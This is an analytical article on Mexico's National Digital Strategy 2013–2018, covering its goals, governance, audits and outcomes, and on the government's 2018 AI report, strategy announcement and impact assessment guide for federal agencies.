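# Mexico's National Digital Strategy 2013–2018 and its 2018 AI strategy

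## The 2013 strategy: its origins, goals and governing bodies

The National Digital Strategy (Estrategia Digital Nacional, or EDN) was the Mexican federal government's plan for spreading and using digital technology between 2013 and 2018. President Enrique Peña Nieto's government published it in November 2013, and a unit in the Office of the President, the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional (the Coordination), ran it. In 2018 the same unit produced Mexico's first federal work on artificial intelligence (AI), which consisted of a commissioned report, a short list of government actions and a set of principles for using AI in public bodies. The 2013 strategy dealt with more basic things, including broadband, online paperwork, medical records and computers in schools.

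### Earlier agendas and the telecommunications reform

Mexico had several digital agendas before the 2013 strategy, some of them from outside government. Two industry associations and a foundation published *Visión México 2020* in 2006. In April 2011 a wider group, with members from business, universities and both chambers of Congress, gave the federal government a National Digital Agenda. The communications ministry drew on both for the federal government's *AgendaDigital.mx*, which it issued in 2012, the last year of the previous administration. This agenda ran to 2015 and had six objectives, 23 lines of action and 77 strategies. According to the agenda, Mexico had 40.6 million internet users at the end of 2011, almost twice as many as five years earlier. In towns of more than 15,000 people, 30% of households had an internet connection, but only 3% did in localities of fewer than 2,500.

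The incoming government's diagnostic report found a lack of leadership in the bodies responsible for overseeing the 2006–2012 digital agenda. It proposed a single coordinating body that would set objectives and targets and steer the ministries towards them. *Estrategia Digital Nacional*, a performance audit covering 2017 by the federal audit office (Auditoría Superior de la Federación), later summarized the report. A new government's judgment of its predecessor calls for some caution, but the design of the 2013 strategy followed directly from this finding.

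The strategy's other starting point was a constitutional reform of telecommunications and economic competition, which Peña Nieto promulgated on 10 June 2013. The reform amended eight articles of the constitution, including Article 6, which now obliged the state to guarantee a right of access to information and communication technologies. Transitional articles also required the state to build a national fibre-optic backbone, set up a shared mobile network that would sell capacity wholesale to operators, and connect public buildings to broadband. Implementing laws followed in July 2014.

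In his foreword to the Presidencia de la República's *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (2013), Peña Nieto presented the strategy as the way to put the new right into practice. The reform aimed mainly to improve supply through competition, investment and lower prices. The strategy was also meant to promote use, on the argument that network access does little for people who have no reason or ability to use it.

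### Five objectives and five enablers

The strategy has five objectives, divided into 23 secondary objectives, and five "enablers" (*habilitadores*), cross-cutting conditions on which all the objectives depend. Much of the detail is in an earlier text, the *Programa para un Gobierno Cercano y Moderno 2013-2018* (Close and Modern Government Programme), which the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación, published on 30 August 2013. Footnotes in the strategy link each objective to a numbered part of the programme.

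The first objective, government transformation, meant rebuilding relations between state and citizen around the citizen's experience of public services. The government undertook to compile a national catalogue of official procedures, put them online and gather them in one portal, the National Single Window. Telecompaper's trade-press report *Mexico unveils National Digital Strategy* (2013) put the number of procedures at around 700. The Presidency chose the United Nations e-government survey, in which Mexico then ranked 55th, as an external measure for this objective.

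Under the digital economy objective, the economy ministry was to help very small firms finance technology purchases through a public Entrepreneur Fund and to promote mobile banking to increase financial inclusion. In education, the government committed to supplying schools with computers and connections and to bringing digital technology into teacher training. The same heading covered preserving Mexico's cultural heritage in digital form.

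Health had some of the most specific commitments. According to the programme's diagnosis, patients who moved to another municipality or state left their medical history behind. The government planned to introduce an electronic clinical record, birth certificate and vaccination card, and common standards that would let the separate public health institutions exchange data. Peña Nieto announced at the launch that work on the birth certificate and an electronic health booklet would begin in 2014.

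The fifth objective, civic innovation and citizen participation, concerned new ways for citizens and officials to solve public problems together. Its loosely related commitments included tools for reporting offences on digital platforms and the use of technology to limit damage from natural disasters.

The mixture makes more sense given that the fifth objective was also called citizen security (seguridad ciudadana). Telecompaper listed it as "public safety". The Gobierno de la República's *Estrategia Digital Nacional* (2013), a two-page fact sheet from the same month, also put it fifth and defined it as the use of technology to promote safety and to prevent and mitigate disaster damage. The University of Guadalajara (UdeG) repeated the label from the Presidency's list. Years later, the Auditoría Superior de la Federación still gave citizen security as the fifth objective in one passage, but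 sorted projects under civic innovation and participation in another.

The most likely explanation is that the government kept the commitments from part 5.5 of the August programme but changed the title. Part 5.5, "Strengthen citizen security using digital media", has seven lines of action, one of which is to use technology to encourage civic innovation. The footnotes to the published strategy link the fifth objective to part 5.5 and to all seven lines, so the government seems to have named the objective after one of them. Its motive is unclear, but the new name may have better suited Mexico's role at the time as co-chair of the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance for transparency.

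Connectivity has ten initiatives, the most of any enabler, and the strategy's footnotes trace half of them to the June reform. The government planned to extend the fibre backbone to underserved markets, deploy the shared mobile network, and bring broadband to a set number of public buildings each year through the México Conectado programme. For inclusion and digital skills, it planned a national network of community training centres and a campaign aimed especially at indigenous people, older people, people with disabilities and those in extreme poverty.

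The strategy paired interoperability, the ability of separate government systems to exchange data, with digital identity. Each person and company would have a single administrative identity that would give access to every online public service. For the legal framework, officials were to harmonize the rules on procedures, technology purchases and electronic signatures, while the Office of the President would define Mexico's position on internet governance. Open data meant releasing public information in free, machine-readable formats, under licences that let anyone reuse it for any purpose. The government promised a national open data policy and a mechanism to monitor how federal bodies applied it.

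### The digitization index and the target for 2018

The government adopted a digitization index to measure the strategy as a whole. Raúl Katz and two co-authors had calculated the index for 184 countries, with data from 2004 onwards. It combines six components, which the strategy's annex sets out as follows.

| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Affordability | Prices of fixed lines, mobile calls and broadband, adjusted for income per head |
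| Reliability | Investment per inhabitant in fixed, mobile and broadband networks |
| Access | Coverage and take-up of networks, and ownership of computers |
| Capacity | International bandwidth per user and broadband speed |
| Use | Internet users, online retail, e-government, social media, text messages and spending on data |
| Human capital | Engineers as a share of the population, and workers with secondary education |

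Scores below 20 count as "limited", 20 to 35 as "emerging", 35 to 50 as "transitional" and above 50 as "advanced". Mexico scored 37.05 in 2011, which placed it last among the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and fifth in Latin America. The target for 2018 was 59.29. The Presidencia de la República described the goal as reaching the OECD average and matching the leading country in Latin America, then Chile.

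Closing the 22.24-point gap between 2011 and 2018 required the score to rise by 60%, or about 3.2 points a year. Mexico would start just above the floor of the transitional band, enter the advanced band around 2015 if progress were even, and finish more than nine points above the advanced band's floor. But the baseline was already two years old when the strategy appeared. If the score had not changed since 2011, Mexico would have needed to gain about 4.4 points a year over the remaining five years.

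The numerical target also doesn't match the stated goal of catching up with the OECD average, because that average can change. Mexico could reach 59.29 and still fall short if other OECD countries improved faster than the government expected, or it could catch up with a lower score if they stagnated.

An index of this kind can compare countries and show whether general conditions for digital life have improved over several years, but it is a poor measure of what one government's strategy achieved. Of the two dozen or so measures behind the score, only the e-government index measures public services directly, and none covers whether a clinic shares its records or a ministry publishes its data. Most of the others depend heavily on telephone companies, their regulator, household incomes and schooling that people completed years before. Cheaper mobile calls would raise Mexico's score whether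 they came from the strategy, from the June reform or from competition that was coming anyway. The count of text messages could even lower the score as people use digital technology more, because those who switch to internet chat send fewer texts.

The August programme attached a second indicator to the digital strategy, the share of people aged 16 to 74 who had used the internet to deal with public authorities in the previous three months. The government aimed to raise this share from 1.2% in 2012 to 1.5% in 2018, a strikingly small increase given its plan to put hundreds of procedures online. The target for the first indicator was demanding, although the government had less direct influence over what that indicator measured.

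### The Coordination, the ministries and the commission

The strategy's formal authority came from the planning system. The constitution requires federal programmes to conform to a national development plan, as the Presidencia de la República explained in the introduction to its 2013–2018 plan. That plan, which took effect in May 2013, called for a national digital strategy under the cross-cutting heading "Close and Modern Government". The August programme then set obligations under that heading.

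A presidential decree made the programme binding on all federal ministries and agencies, which had to take account of its objectives and lines of action when they drew up their own programmes. The digital strategy is the fifth of the programme's five objectives and accounts for 62 of its 207 lines of action. Some of the 62 apply to every federal body, some are coordinating tasks, and others fall to particular institutions. Several of the health commitments, for example, bind the health ministry, the two main social security institutes, the state oil company Pemex, the navy and the army. The decree required the finance ministry to monitor the whole programme and publish progress at the start of each year. Any action that cost money depended on what each agency's annual budget allowed.

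The Diario Oficial de la Federación names the Coordination as the body in charge of follow-up for all 62 lines. Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruiz headed it and signed the strategy's introduction. According to the Auditoría Superior de la Federación, the internal regulations of the Office of the President empowered the Coordination to guide ministries and agencies in carrying out policy, issue recommendations on information technology, and track and evaluate their work. The Coordination could therefore advise and monitor, while the Ministry of Public Administration (Secretaría de la Función Pública, or SFP), which had its own digital government unit, kept the legal power to regulate digital government until 30 November 2018.

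An agreement of December 2005 had created a permanent interministerial commission for the development of e-government, known by its Spanish initials as CIDGE. It worked partly through subcommissions, including ones on open data, interoperability and, by 2018, artificial intelligence. On 2 September 2013 the Coordination wrote to the Ministry of Public Administration asking to use the commission as the forum for coordinating the strategy. The Office of the President could not show the auditors that it had sought any change to the 2005 agreement. In the auditors' view, the Coordination was therefore a permanent invitee that could only comment on other members' proposals.

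The unit backed by the president could only make recommendations, while the ministry with the power to regulate was not in charge of the strategy. The government defended this arrangement by pointing to the president's backing. In the strategy, the Presidencia de la República argued that Mexico had a coordinating body within the federal government for the first time, and that this had made it possible for all departments to work on a common plan. It added that the Presidency's commitment made the highest authority in the country responsible for carrying out the strategy. The claim to be first is somewhat exaggerated, since the commission had existed for almost eight years. Still, the argument is a reasonable answer to a diagnosis of weak leadership, because ministries with separate budgets and habits are more likely to cooperate when the president's office asks. Unlike a legal power, however,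 this influence depends on the president's continued interest and ends with his term.

In *Notas sobre la Estrategia Digital Nacional*, written on 17 December, a few weeks after the launch, Miguel Ángel Casillas (2013) complained that citizens had no way of knowing whom to hold to account. Casillas, an education researcher at the Universidad Veracruzana, thought a document of this kind was very necessary but that this one was very unlikely to be carried out. He found no clear targets or indicators, no estimate of costs, not even for maintenance and repairs, and no assessment of what earlier governments had achieved. He was more critical still of the plans for education, objecting that the promise of equipment ignored schools that had earth floors or no electricity. He also thought it absurd to talk of creating digital universities when the existing ones needed to bring the technology into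 their teaching.

Part of this criticism is too harsh. The strategy had a numerical target, and the August programme named an office to follow up each line of action and, in many cases, the ministry that had to carry it out. But there were only two indicators for the 62 lines of action, so most of the commitments had no measure of success, and the programme did not estimate their cost. Casillas was also right that the strategy lacked a diagnosis. The 2012 agenda had compared households in towns and villages, while the 2013 strategy described Mexico's position mainly through one national score.

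That omission bears on his most serious charge, that the strategy did not address the digital divide and would probably deepen inequality. The plans for community training centres and for a campaign among the poorest groups are evidence against the claim that it ignored the divide. His forecast about inequality could not be tested against the target the government had chosen, because a national score can rise even if only the cities improve.

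## How the strategy was carried out and what auditors found, 2014–2018

Most of the evidence on how far the strategy was carried out comes from the government's own offices and from two performance audits that the federal audit office finished on 28 January 2019. One audit examined the Presidencia de la República, which housed the Coordination, and the other the Ministry of Public Administration. Both cover 2017, with some figures going back to 2014. The same two officials signed both audits, but the conclusions differ sharply.

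### The National Single Window, from decree to use

A decree of 3 February 2015 made the promised National Single Window a legal obligation. Yolanda Martínez of the Coordination summarized its terms in IPAE's *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones* (2018), the slides of a talk for a Peruvian business association. Federal ministries, agencies and state enterprises all had to connect their electronic procedures to the portal, gob.mx, and move their websites' public information there, using only the resources they already had.

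By her talk in September 2018, Martínez had counted 1.1 billion page views since 3 August 2015, about half of them from mobile devices. Traffic jumped after the earthquake of 19 September 2017, when people could use the portal to look for relatives in hospitals, find shelters and report damaged buildings.

Martínez also counted more than 5,500 digital services. The audit of the ministry lists several other totals for 2017 because officials counted information pages, forms and whole procedures separately.

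| Measure, 2017 | Achieved | Planned or eligible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information pages on procedures | 2,607 | 3,220 | 81.0% |
| Downloadable forms turned into web forms | 945 | 720 | 131.3% |
| Digitized procedures, running total | 5,405 | 5,774 | 93.6% |
| Procedures digitized, out of those agencies considered suitable | 4,340 | 6,303 | 68.9% |

The last row is probably the best guide to what citizens could do online, since the auditors described these procedures as "end-to-end" services. Their number had more than tripled, from about 1,300 in 2014 to 4,340, but 3,455 of these belonged to the education sector. In the rest of the federal government, agencies had digitized 885 of 1,732 procedures, or 51%. The health sector had digitized 92 of 414 and the Mexican Social Security Institute 3 of 24, despite the strategy's detailed commitments on health.

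State governments joined unevenly. In 2017 the ministry had agreements with 26 of the 32 states. Twenty-one of those 26 had put a combined 610 procedures on the portal, and the other five had put none. There were no annual work plans to measure their progress against. After the auditors raised this, the ministry showed them plans for 2018 and four new agreements with states.

The evidence on use of online government services is mixed. According to household surveys by the national statistics institute, INEGI, 28.0% of internet users dealt with the government online in 2017, up from 20.8% in 2015. The number of people who paid for government procedures online rose from about 465,000 in 2014 to 1.74 million in 2017, but their share of everyone who paid for anything online fell from 24.2% to 17.9% because other online payments grew faster.

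A separate INEGI survey suggests even less change. Just under 10% of adults had continued or finished a procedure, or paid for a service, on a government website in 2015, and the share was much the same in 2017. López Galván (2019) reports these figures in *Análisis de la Estrategia Digital Nacional, 2013-2018*, a master's thesis at the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

The government easily met its official target for online contact with public authorities. The indicator rose from 1.2% in 2012 to 14.74% in 2015 and 22.68% in 2017, with no figures for 2013 or 2014. The August 2013 programme gave the 2018 target as 1.5%, but later monitoring documents give it as 15%, so the earlier figure may have been a misprint. The gob.mx portal can hardly explain most of the increase, because it opened only in 2015. A change in measurement seems a likelier cause of such a large jump.

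Martínez's slides report 85% user satisfaction but don't explain how the Coordination measured it. The *Ficha de Monitoreo de Políticas Sociales*, a monitoring sheet from CONEVAL, the federal council that evaluates social policy, gives a figure of 71.7% for federal services as a whole in 2016. That was up only slightly from the starting value of 71.1% and short of the 80% target. The two figures cover different services, so people may have liked the portal while their opinion of the agencies behind it hardly changed.

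### Open data and connectivity

The Ministry of Public Administration issued the main rules for open data in 2015 and revised its implementation guide in December 2017. By then federal bodies had released 95.4% of the groups of data they had identified as priorities, or about 2,457, up from 667 in 2014. Each body chose its own priorities, so the percentage is weak evidence of whether it released the data that outsiders most wanted.

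Martínez reported that 267 federal bodies were publishing more than 37,000 data resources, with over 418,000 downloads. The most popular file, downloaded 5,201 times, listed the requirements for joining the army and air force. Of the 28 state governments with open data agreements, 15 had published nothing by 2017, and Puebla and Jalisco accounted for 585 of the 820 state datasets.

López Galván cited favourable foreign rankings that placed Mexico fifth among 35 OECD members and first in Latin America for open data. He also argued that alleged spying on civil society organizations had lost the government important partners and harmed its open government projects.

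The evaluations cover connectivity much less, and neither audit examined the México Conectado programme or the shared mobile network. Connectivity scored 100% on the Coordination's tracking website, but López Galván found only two initiatives linked to that enabler, compared with ten in the 2013 strategy. In *La brecha digital y su relación con la Estrategia Digital Nacional 2013-2018* (June 2014), written when the shared network was still a plan, Hidalgo Konishi expected it to help new competitors enter the market. He also thought the strategy left gaps for indigenous people, older people and other disadvantaged groups.

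Internet use grew. Martínez, citing INEGI and an internet industry association, said the number of users had risen 93%, from 40.9 million in 2012 to 79.1 million in 2017. But INEGI's own total for 2017 was 71.3 million, which would make the increase 74%. Half of all households had a connection that year, and 86% of users lived in urban areas.

### How the Coordination arrived at 94%

Martínez's slides also contained the government's broadest claim, which was that it had made 94% progress in fulfilling the strategy across 69 lines of action. IPAE's slides give no method. López Galván found the formula behind the figure on the government's México Digital website. The Coordination divided the number of lines it had marked as fulfilled by the number planned:

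65 ÷ 69 × 100 = 94.2%

The other four lines were "in process". The August 2013 programme had assigned only 62 lines to the digital strategy, and the Coordination added seven from the programme's chapter on open government. Six of the seven concerned citizen participation and open data, and the seventh called for a single platform for useful public information.

By October 2018 the website showed all five enablers and three of the five objectives at 100%, and the other two objectives, digital economy and health, at 80%. López Galván objected that a line could only be marked as fulfilled or in process, regardless of the quality of the work or what its users thought of it. The Coordination also ignored the strategy's 23 secondary objectives when it calculated the scores. One of these was to expand education through digital media, with more online programmes and graduates. The website did not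 count the programmes or the graduates, and instead listed the national open and distance university, which the previous government had founded.

The auditors confirmed that the website showed 65 lines as fulfilled, but the Presidency could not document the criteria for that status or the actions that justified it. In 2018 the Coordination wrote to 26 institutions asking for evidence of everything they had done since December 2012. It gave the auditors the material that 20 of them supplied, but did not explain how it would use it.

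### The audit of the Presidency

The Presidencia de la República had to explain to the auditors how it had led and evaluated the strategy. The auditors compared its account with minutes, letters and drafts, and found that in 2017 it had no documented procedure for guiding ministries. It also could not coordinate them through the interministerial commission, because it was only a permanent guest there.

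The Presidency replied that it had worked through the commission to develop 15 digital tools with 16 federal bodies that year. The commission's minutes showed the Presidency proposing three of them: a cybersecurity strategy, an update of the open data guide, and a revision of the federal rules on information technology. The auditors found no record of how it had guided work on the other 12. For example, the Coordination supplied a draft of a technical standard on preserving electronic documents, with comments, but no evidence that it had sent them to the ministry, and for the 911 emergency app it supplied web links.

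From 2014 to 2017, the Presidency claimed a part in 58 tools. The auditors confirmed that all 58 had been published and were working, but could document the Presidency's guidance for only three.

Missing paperwork does not prove that the Coordination did nothing. Much of its influence was supposed to come from the president's backing, and informal pressure leaves few written records. The Coordination's evidence on the 12 tools came in a letter dated 28 January 2019, almost two months after the change of government, so the officials who answered may not have been those who did the work. Even so, an office whose main task was to guide and monitor others should have kept some record of doing so. When the Coordination asked ministries in 2014 to name contacts for the strategy, it left out the Ministry of Public Administration, which regulated digital government.

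The Coordination was also small. It spent 20.9 million pesos in 2017, or 1.4% of the 1,528 million pesos in the budget programme for advising and supporting the president. The digital government unit in the Ministry of Public Administration spent 49.8 million. The only performance indicator for the Presidency's budget programme was the share of its planned budget that it spent, which reached 100%.

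The auditors made 13 recommendations, most of them for written procedures, better records and indicators of results. The Presidency argued that the federal manual on internal control did not apply to it because it was not a ministry, but the auditors still recommended new controls. In their final opinion, they concluded that they could not determine from the results what the Presidency had contributed to the adoption of digital technology.

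### The audit of the ministry

The Ministry of Public Administration's job was more tangible and easier for the auditors to check. Between 2014 and 2017 it issued 56 rules on digital government and open data. Of these, 47 were guides, eight were administrative provisions and one set out technical criteria. The ministry issued 37 of the 56 in 2016.

It also reviewed agencies' plans for technology spending. In 2017 it gave favourable technical opinions on 28 projects worth 797 million pesos. The auditors classed 25 of them as aligned with the digital strategy but only 12 as aligned with the Close and Modern Government Programme, which is odd because the digital strategy was one of that programme's five objectives. The test for alignment must have been loose, and passing it does not show that the strategy influenced what agencies bought.

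The auditors found two main weaknesses: the ministry could not show that it had harmonized the rules on electronic signatures, and it had not coordinated compliance with the strategy. On the second point, the ministry replied that the Presidency, through the Coordination, was responsible for following up the lines of action. The auditors answered that the ministry's own organization manual gave it this power.

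The ministry added that it could no longer correct these faults because Congress had moved its digital powers to the Presidency. The auditors accepted this and made no recommendations. In their final opinion, which was much milder, they said the ministry's work "showed progress" and had promoted the use of technology in government, despite the two weaknesses.

Some of the evidence for that opinion is weak. The auditors credited the ministry with digitizing 81% of the procedures planned for 2017, but an earlier table in the same audit lists the 2,607 out of 3,220 behind that figure as information pages. The auditors also judged the ministry and the Presidency by different standards. In the ministry's audit, they took Mexico's good positions in international rankings of e-government and open data as a sign that the ministry's work had promoted digital technology. In the Presidency's audit,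 they cited the same rankings but said nobody could tell whether the Presidency's leadership had contributed to them. The second reading is sounder, and it applies equally to the ministry.

The 94% completion rate and the critical audit can both be accurate because the Coordination counted actions that anyone in government had carried out, while the auditors asked whether the Coordination had caused those actions and whether they had made a difference. For example, if the health ministry built an app on its own initiative and few people used it, the app could count as a fulfilled line of action without being evidence that the Presidency had led well or that health care had improved. The 94% is still weaker evidence than an ordinary completion rate because outsiders cannot check how the Coordination decided that a line was complete.

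### No digitization index after 2013

The government measured the strategy as a whole with a digitization index, whose last published value is for 2013. Mexico scored 42.55 that year, compared with 53.82 for Chile and a target of 59.29 for 2018. CONEVAL calculated that the country had closed 24.73% of the gap between its 2011 score and the target, and rated this "insufficient".

The strategy contributed little or nothing even to that quarter of the distance, because it appeared only in November of that year. The score had risen by 5.5 points in the two previous years. At that pace, it would have reached about 56 by 2018, only about three points below the target. A score close to 59 would therefore have been weak evidence that the strategy had worked.

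The government explained the gap in a note to its last annual report, which López Galván quotes. It said the consultancy that created the index had not published an update and did not produce the index at regular intervals because it was not an international organization. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the government had picked the index and could have commissioned new calculations. On 8 October 2018 the Presidency began arrangements with the finance ministry for a study. It also planned an agreement with the development bank CAF to measure progress since 2012. The two sides were due to sign it on 30 November, the last day of Peña Nieto's term, but never did.

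Other international measures only partly fill the gap. In the United Nations e-government survey, which the Presidency had named as an external benchmark in 2013, Mexico's overall score rose from 0.5733 in 2014 to 0.6818 in 2018. But its rank fell from 55th when the strategy was launched to 64th, because other countries improved faster. Its score for online services, the part closest to the work on gob.mx, rose from 0.6614 to 0.9236 and overtook Chile's. Telecommunications infrastructure held Mexico back, with a score of 0.4173 against Chile's 0.5377.

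## The AI report, strategy and principles of 2018

The Mexican government began working on AI in 2017, which led to three documents in the last nine months of Peña Nieto's term.

| Document | Who produced it | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution* (the 2018 report) | Oxford Insights and C Minds | June 2018 | Consultants' advice |
| *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018* (the 2018 AI strategy) | Office of the President | March 2018 | Announcement of five government actions |
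| Principles and impact analysis guide for AI in the federal administration | The Coordination, the Ministry of Public Administration and an AI subcommission | November 2018 | Guidelines for federal bodies |

Later accounts often confuse the consultants' report with the government's strategy. *Mexico AI Strategy*, by DataGovHub, a research project at George Washington University, presents the consultants' recommendations as the national strategy. *AI Policy*, a comparison of five AI strategies by Rieder, Ng and colleagues, also treats the report as the strategy. The mistake matters because the consultants proposed new institutions and legal changes that are not among the government's five actions.

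### What the consultants recommended

The British Embassy in Mexico commissioned the report and the UK government's Prosperity Fund paid for it, according to Rieder and colleagues. The Mexican government collaborated, and Enrique Zapata and Constanza Gomez-Mont describe it as a joint commissioner. Both writers had an interest in how these events were presented, since Gomez-Mont runs C Minds and Zapata, by then an executive at the development bank CAF, had taken part in the government's AI work. The OECD lists Martinho-Truswell as the report's first author.

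Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the report drew on the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, by University of Guadalajara researchers García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), reports more than 60 interviews. Both figures can be right if some experts contributed without being interviewed.

The recommendations covered five areas, with steps for the short, medium and long term. For government and public services, the consultants proposed a steering group and an Office for AI that would help ministries carry out a national strategy. They expected AI to be useful in health, education and social care, and in the internal work of ministries. For research, they wanted a national AI centre, closer ties between universities and industry, and a "data sandbox", a controlled setting where researchers and companies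 could share data. Their proposals on skills included computational learning in schools, certificates for civil servants, and more master's and doctoral programmes.

On data infrastructure, the report recommended continuing to publish open government data, building datasets that represented Mexico's population, and improving broadband. It also recommended that INAI, the federal data protection institute, update the privacy rules. On ethics and regulation, it proposed an ethics council to issue guidelines and award quality marks, and a review of competition law to take account of the value of data.

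Very little of this was within the Coordination's power. A research centre needed funding, the legal reforms needed approval from Congress, and an autonomous institute was responsible for data protection. The Coordination also had only a few months left, so in practice most of the advice was for the next government.

### The estimate of 9.8 million jobs

The case for acting rested partly on an estimate that 19% of jobs in Mexico, or 9.8 million, could be exposed to automation. Zapata and Gomez-Mont give the period as the next 15 years, but some accounts of the report give 20. Spread evenly, that would be about 650,000 jobs a year over 15 years, or 490,000 a year over 20.

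Zapata and Gomez-Mont do not explain how the consultants reached the figure. The two numbers imply a total of about 51.6 million jobs, close to the number of people then working in Mexico, so the estimate seems to include the informal economy, where more than half of Mexican workers earn their living.

Jobs classed as "exposed" will not necessarily be lost. For estimates of this kind, researchers usually judge which of an occupation's tasks machines could do, set a threshold above which they class the whole occupation as exposed, and count the people who work in it. A small change in the threshold can reclassify millions of workers. The result also leaves out whether employers would find it worth replacing people, which is less likely where wages are low, and whether new kinds of work would appear. The 19% is a reasonable argument for paying attention to training, but it is not a forecast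 of unemployment.

### The five actions

The Office of the President announced its AI strategy in March 2018, with eight months of the term left and a general election due on 1 July. The most detailed descriptions come from Zapata and Gomez-Mont and from OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022), a study of Latin America and the Caribbean. Neither mentions a budget, a deadline or a decree.

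| Action | What followed by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Create an AI subcommission to coordinate work across government | The subcommission existed and helped to produce the November guide |
| Identify uses and needs in industry, and good practice in government | The telecommunications industry chamber had the task of documenting industry uses; its results are unclear |
| Hold a public consultation | The IA2030Mx coalition, formed in 2018, took this on |
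| Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums | Mexico started a United Nations working group with 34 countries and led a regional one on emerging technologies |
| Promote continuity and work towards an official national AI policy | The coalition gave the work a home outside government, but Mexico had no official policy |

The subcommission, part of the interministerial e-government commission, was the most solid result. Zapata and Gomez-Mont describe it as led by the Office of the President, with official places for industry, universities, civil society and some local governments. That gave the Presidency a clearer role in AI than in the rest of digital policy, where it was only a guest on the commission.

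The consultation is harder to judge because accounts of what the government promised differ. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say officials were to consult the public on the report's medium- and long-term recommendations. OECD/CAF describe a broader consultation on the opportunities and challenges of AI in Mexico, and say the coalition held a national consultation soon after it formed. This is probably the "National AI Survey" that the lecture slides *Legislación de IA* list among Mexico's steps on AI. DataGovHub, however, reports that the government did not consult the public on its strategy. The accounts may differ because of who ran the consultation and whether people were commenting on the report or on AI in general.

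According to OECD/CAF, the March strategy drew on the consultants' report, but Cristina Martínez Pinto of C Minds told Malta Business Weekly that the report came out in June. If the narrower version of the promise is correct, and the government undertook in March to consult people on the report's recommendations, those recommendations must already have existed. Officials most likely worked from a draft, and the consultants published the final text three months later.

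It is also unclear whether the strategy was ever a full document. OECD/CAF wrote that it was "not publicly available" and that they could not review it. However, the lecture slides cite it as a Presidency press release on gob.mx, and Zapata and Gomez-Mont link to a text of that name. The most likely explanation is that OECD/CAF were looking for a fuller document than the announcement, and that none existed.

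Only one of the consultants' main proposals, the steering group, clearly reappears in the five actions, as the subcommission. The government did not commit to the AI office, the research centre, the data sandbox, privacy reform or the ethics council. It chose steps it could take quickly and with little money, which was sensible so late in the term, but left the more expensive and contested choices to its successor.

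### How the impact guide worked

In November 2018, the government acted on another of the consultants' suggestions, for guidelines on AI ethics, by publishing 14 principles for AI in federal bodies and a guide for assessing the impact of particular systems. Under the principles, agencies were to explain to users how a system reached its decisions and what risks it carried, build consent and control over personal data into the design, and reduce discriminatory bias. People were to have a way to dispute a decision, and agencies were to settle who was responsible at each stage of a system's life.

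The guide turned these aims into a procedure. Its designers took Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the accompanying questionnaire as their model. OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter of the 2022 study with CAF, sets out the steps. An agency answered questions on five dimensions:

- how the system used and managed data
- the process
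- how autonomous the system was and what it did
- its impact on individuals, companies and society
- its impact on government operations

Each answer produced a score. A multiplier then increased the score according to how many of these areas the matter affected: physical or mental harm, user experience, rules, goals, operations and reputation. The scores placed the system on one of four levels of impact, each with its own duties.

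In a hypothetical example, a ministry receives 200,000 applications for a cash benefit but can fund only 120,000 of them. It trains a system on past decisions to rank applicants by need, and officials pay from the top of the list until the money runs out.

The system uses records of income, household and health, so the ministry gives it a high score for data. Its score for impact on individuals is very high, because a family just below the cut-off receives nothing. Autonomy is harder to assess because officials approve every payment, which suggests a moderate score, but they are unlikely to re-examine 200,000 files. The ministry could go back to its old procedure if the system failed, so the impact on operations is also moderate.

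To see the effect of the multiplier, suppose that an answer about errors is worth three points and that the multiplier equals the number of areas affected. A wrong ranking could harm an applicant's health, break the eligibility rules, defeat the programme's purpose and damage the ministry's reputation. That makes four areas:

3 × 4 = 12

For a system that sorts the ministry's incoming post, where a mistake affects only operations, the same answer would give 3 × 1 = 3. The points are made up, but they show why a system with wide effects would score higher even if its technology were no more advanced.

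The benefit system would reach level IV, the highest. According to the OECD, this level applied when at least two dimensions, including the social and economic one, had high or very high impact.

Before launch, the ministry would have to register the system with the Digital Government Unit of the Ministry of Public Administration and set aside resources to study its effects. It would also have to report ethical concerns, risks and possible unplanned uses, such as another agency using the scores to look for fraud. While the system was in use, the ministry would test its robustness, reliability and integrity every quarter, publish information about the training data and the model's design, and give the public a clear description of the system. Applicants would receive a timely explanation of how and why the system reached its result, including the variables and logic. Every six months, the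 ministry would publish figures on the system's effectiveness and efficiency.

The explanation would be the most useful part for a rejected applicant, because it is hard to contest a ranking without knowing what went into it. But the agency scored its own system, and could lower the result by describing the ranking as only advice to officials. The level IV duties that the OECD lists also include no outside approval or independent audit, so a ministry could meet all of them and still run a poor system.

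### Whether agencies had to use it

There is little sign that the level IV duties were compulsory, although they sound so. OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, classifies the guide as self-regulation, along with codes of conduct and standards. The entry shows no budget or evaluation and mentions no penalty for an agency that ignored the guide. Canada's directive, by contrast, binds federal departments.

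The Ministry of Public Administration could have tried to make the assessment compulsory, but it lost its digital powers on 30 November 2018. The unit that was supposed to receive the registrations therefore lost its authority within weeks of the guide's publication, before agencies could reasonably have assessed many systems.

### Was it Latin America's first AI strategy?

Zapata and Gomez-Mont argue that Mexico was the first country in Latin America, and one of the first ten in the world, to develop an AI strategy. They base this claim on a series of steps in which the government assessed the country's readiness, announced a strategy, created a body to coordinate it, published ethical guidance and helped build a coalition that could outlast the administration. In their view, these steps laid the legal basis for governing AI in the public sector and gave other groups a reason to continue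 the work. They present Mexico as a "blueprint" for other governments.

The dates support the regional claim. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez compared Mexico with Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. The earliest strategy they list from the other five is Colombia's, from late 2019, more than a year and a half after Mexico's announcement.

The claim that Mexico's strategy was the region's first looks better supported than it is because it has been repeated. CAF published Gomez-Mont and Zapata's policy brief, *Mexico* (2020), and employed Zapata. It then co-wrote the 2022 study that repeated the claim. For the strategy's contents, that study relied on reporting by people who had helped create the strategy. Press coverage went further, with Zepeda (2019), in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, crediting Mexico's lead partly to "recent legislation", although the strategy was not a law.

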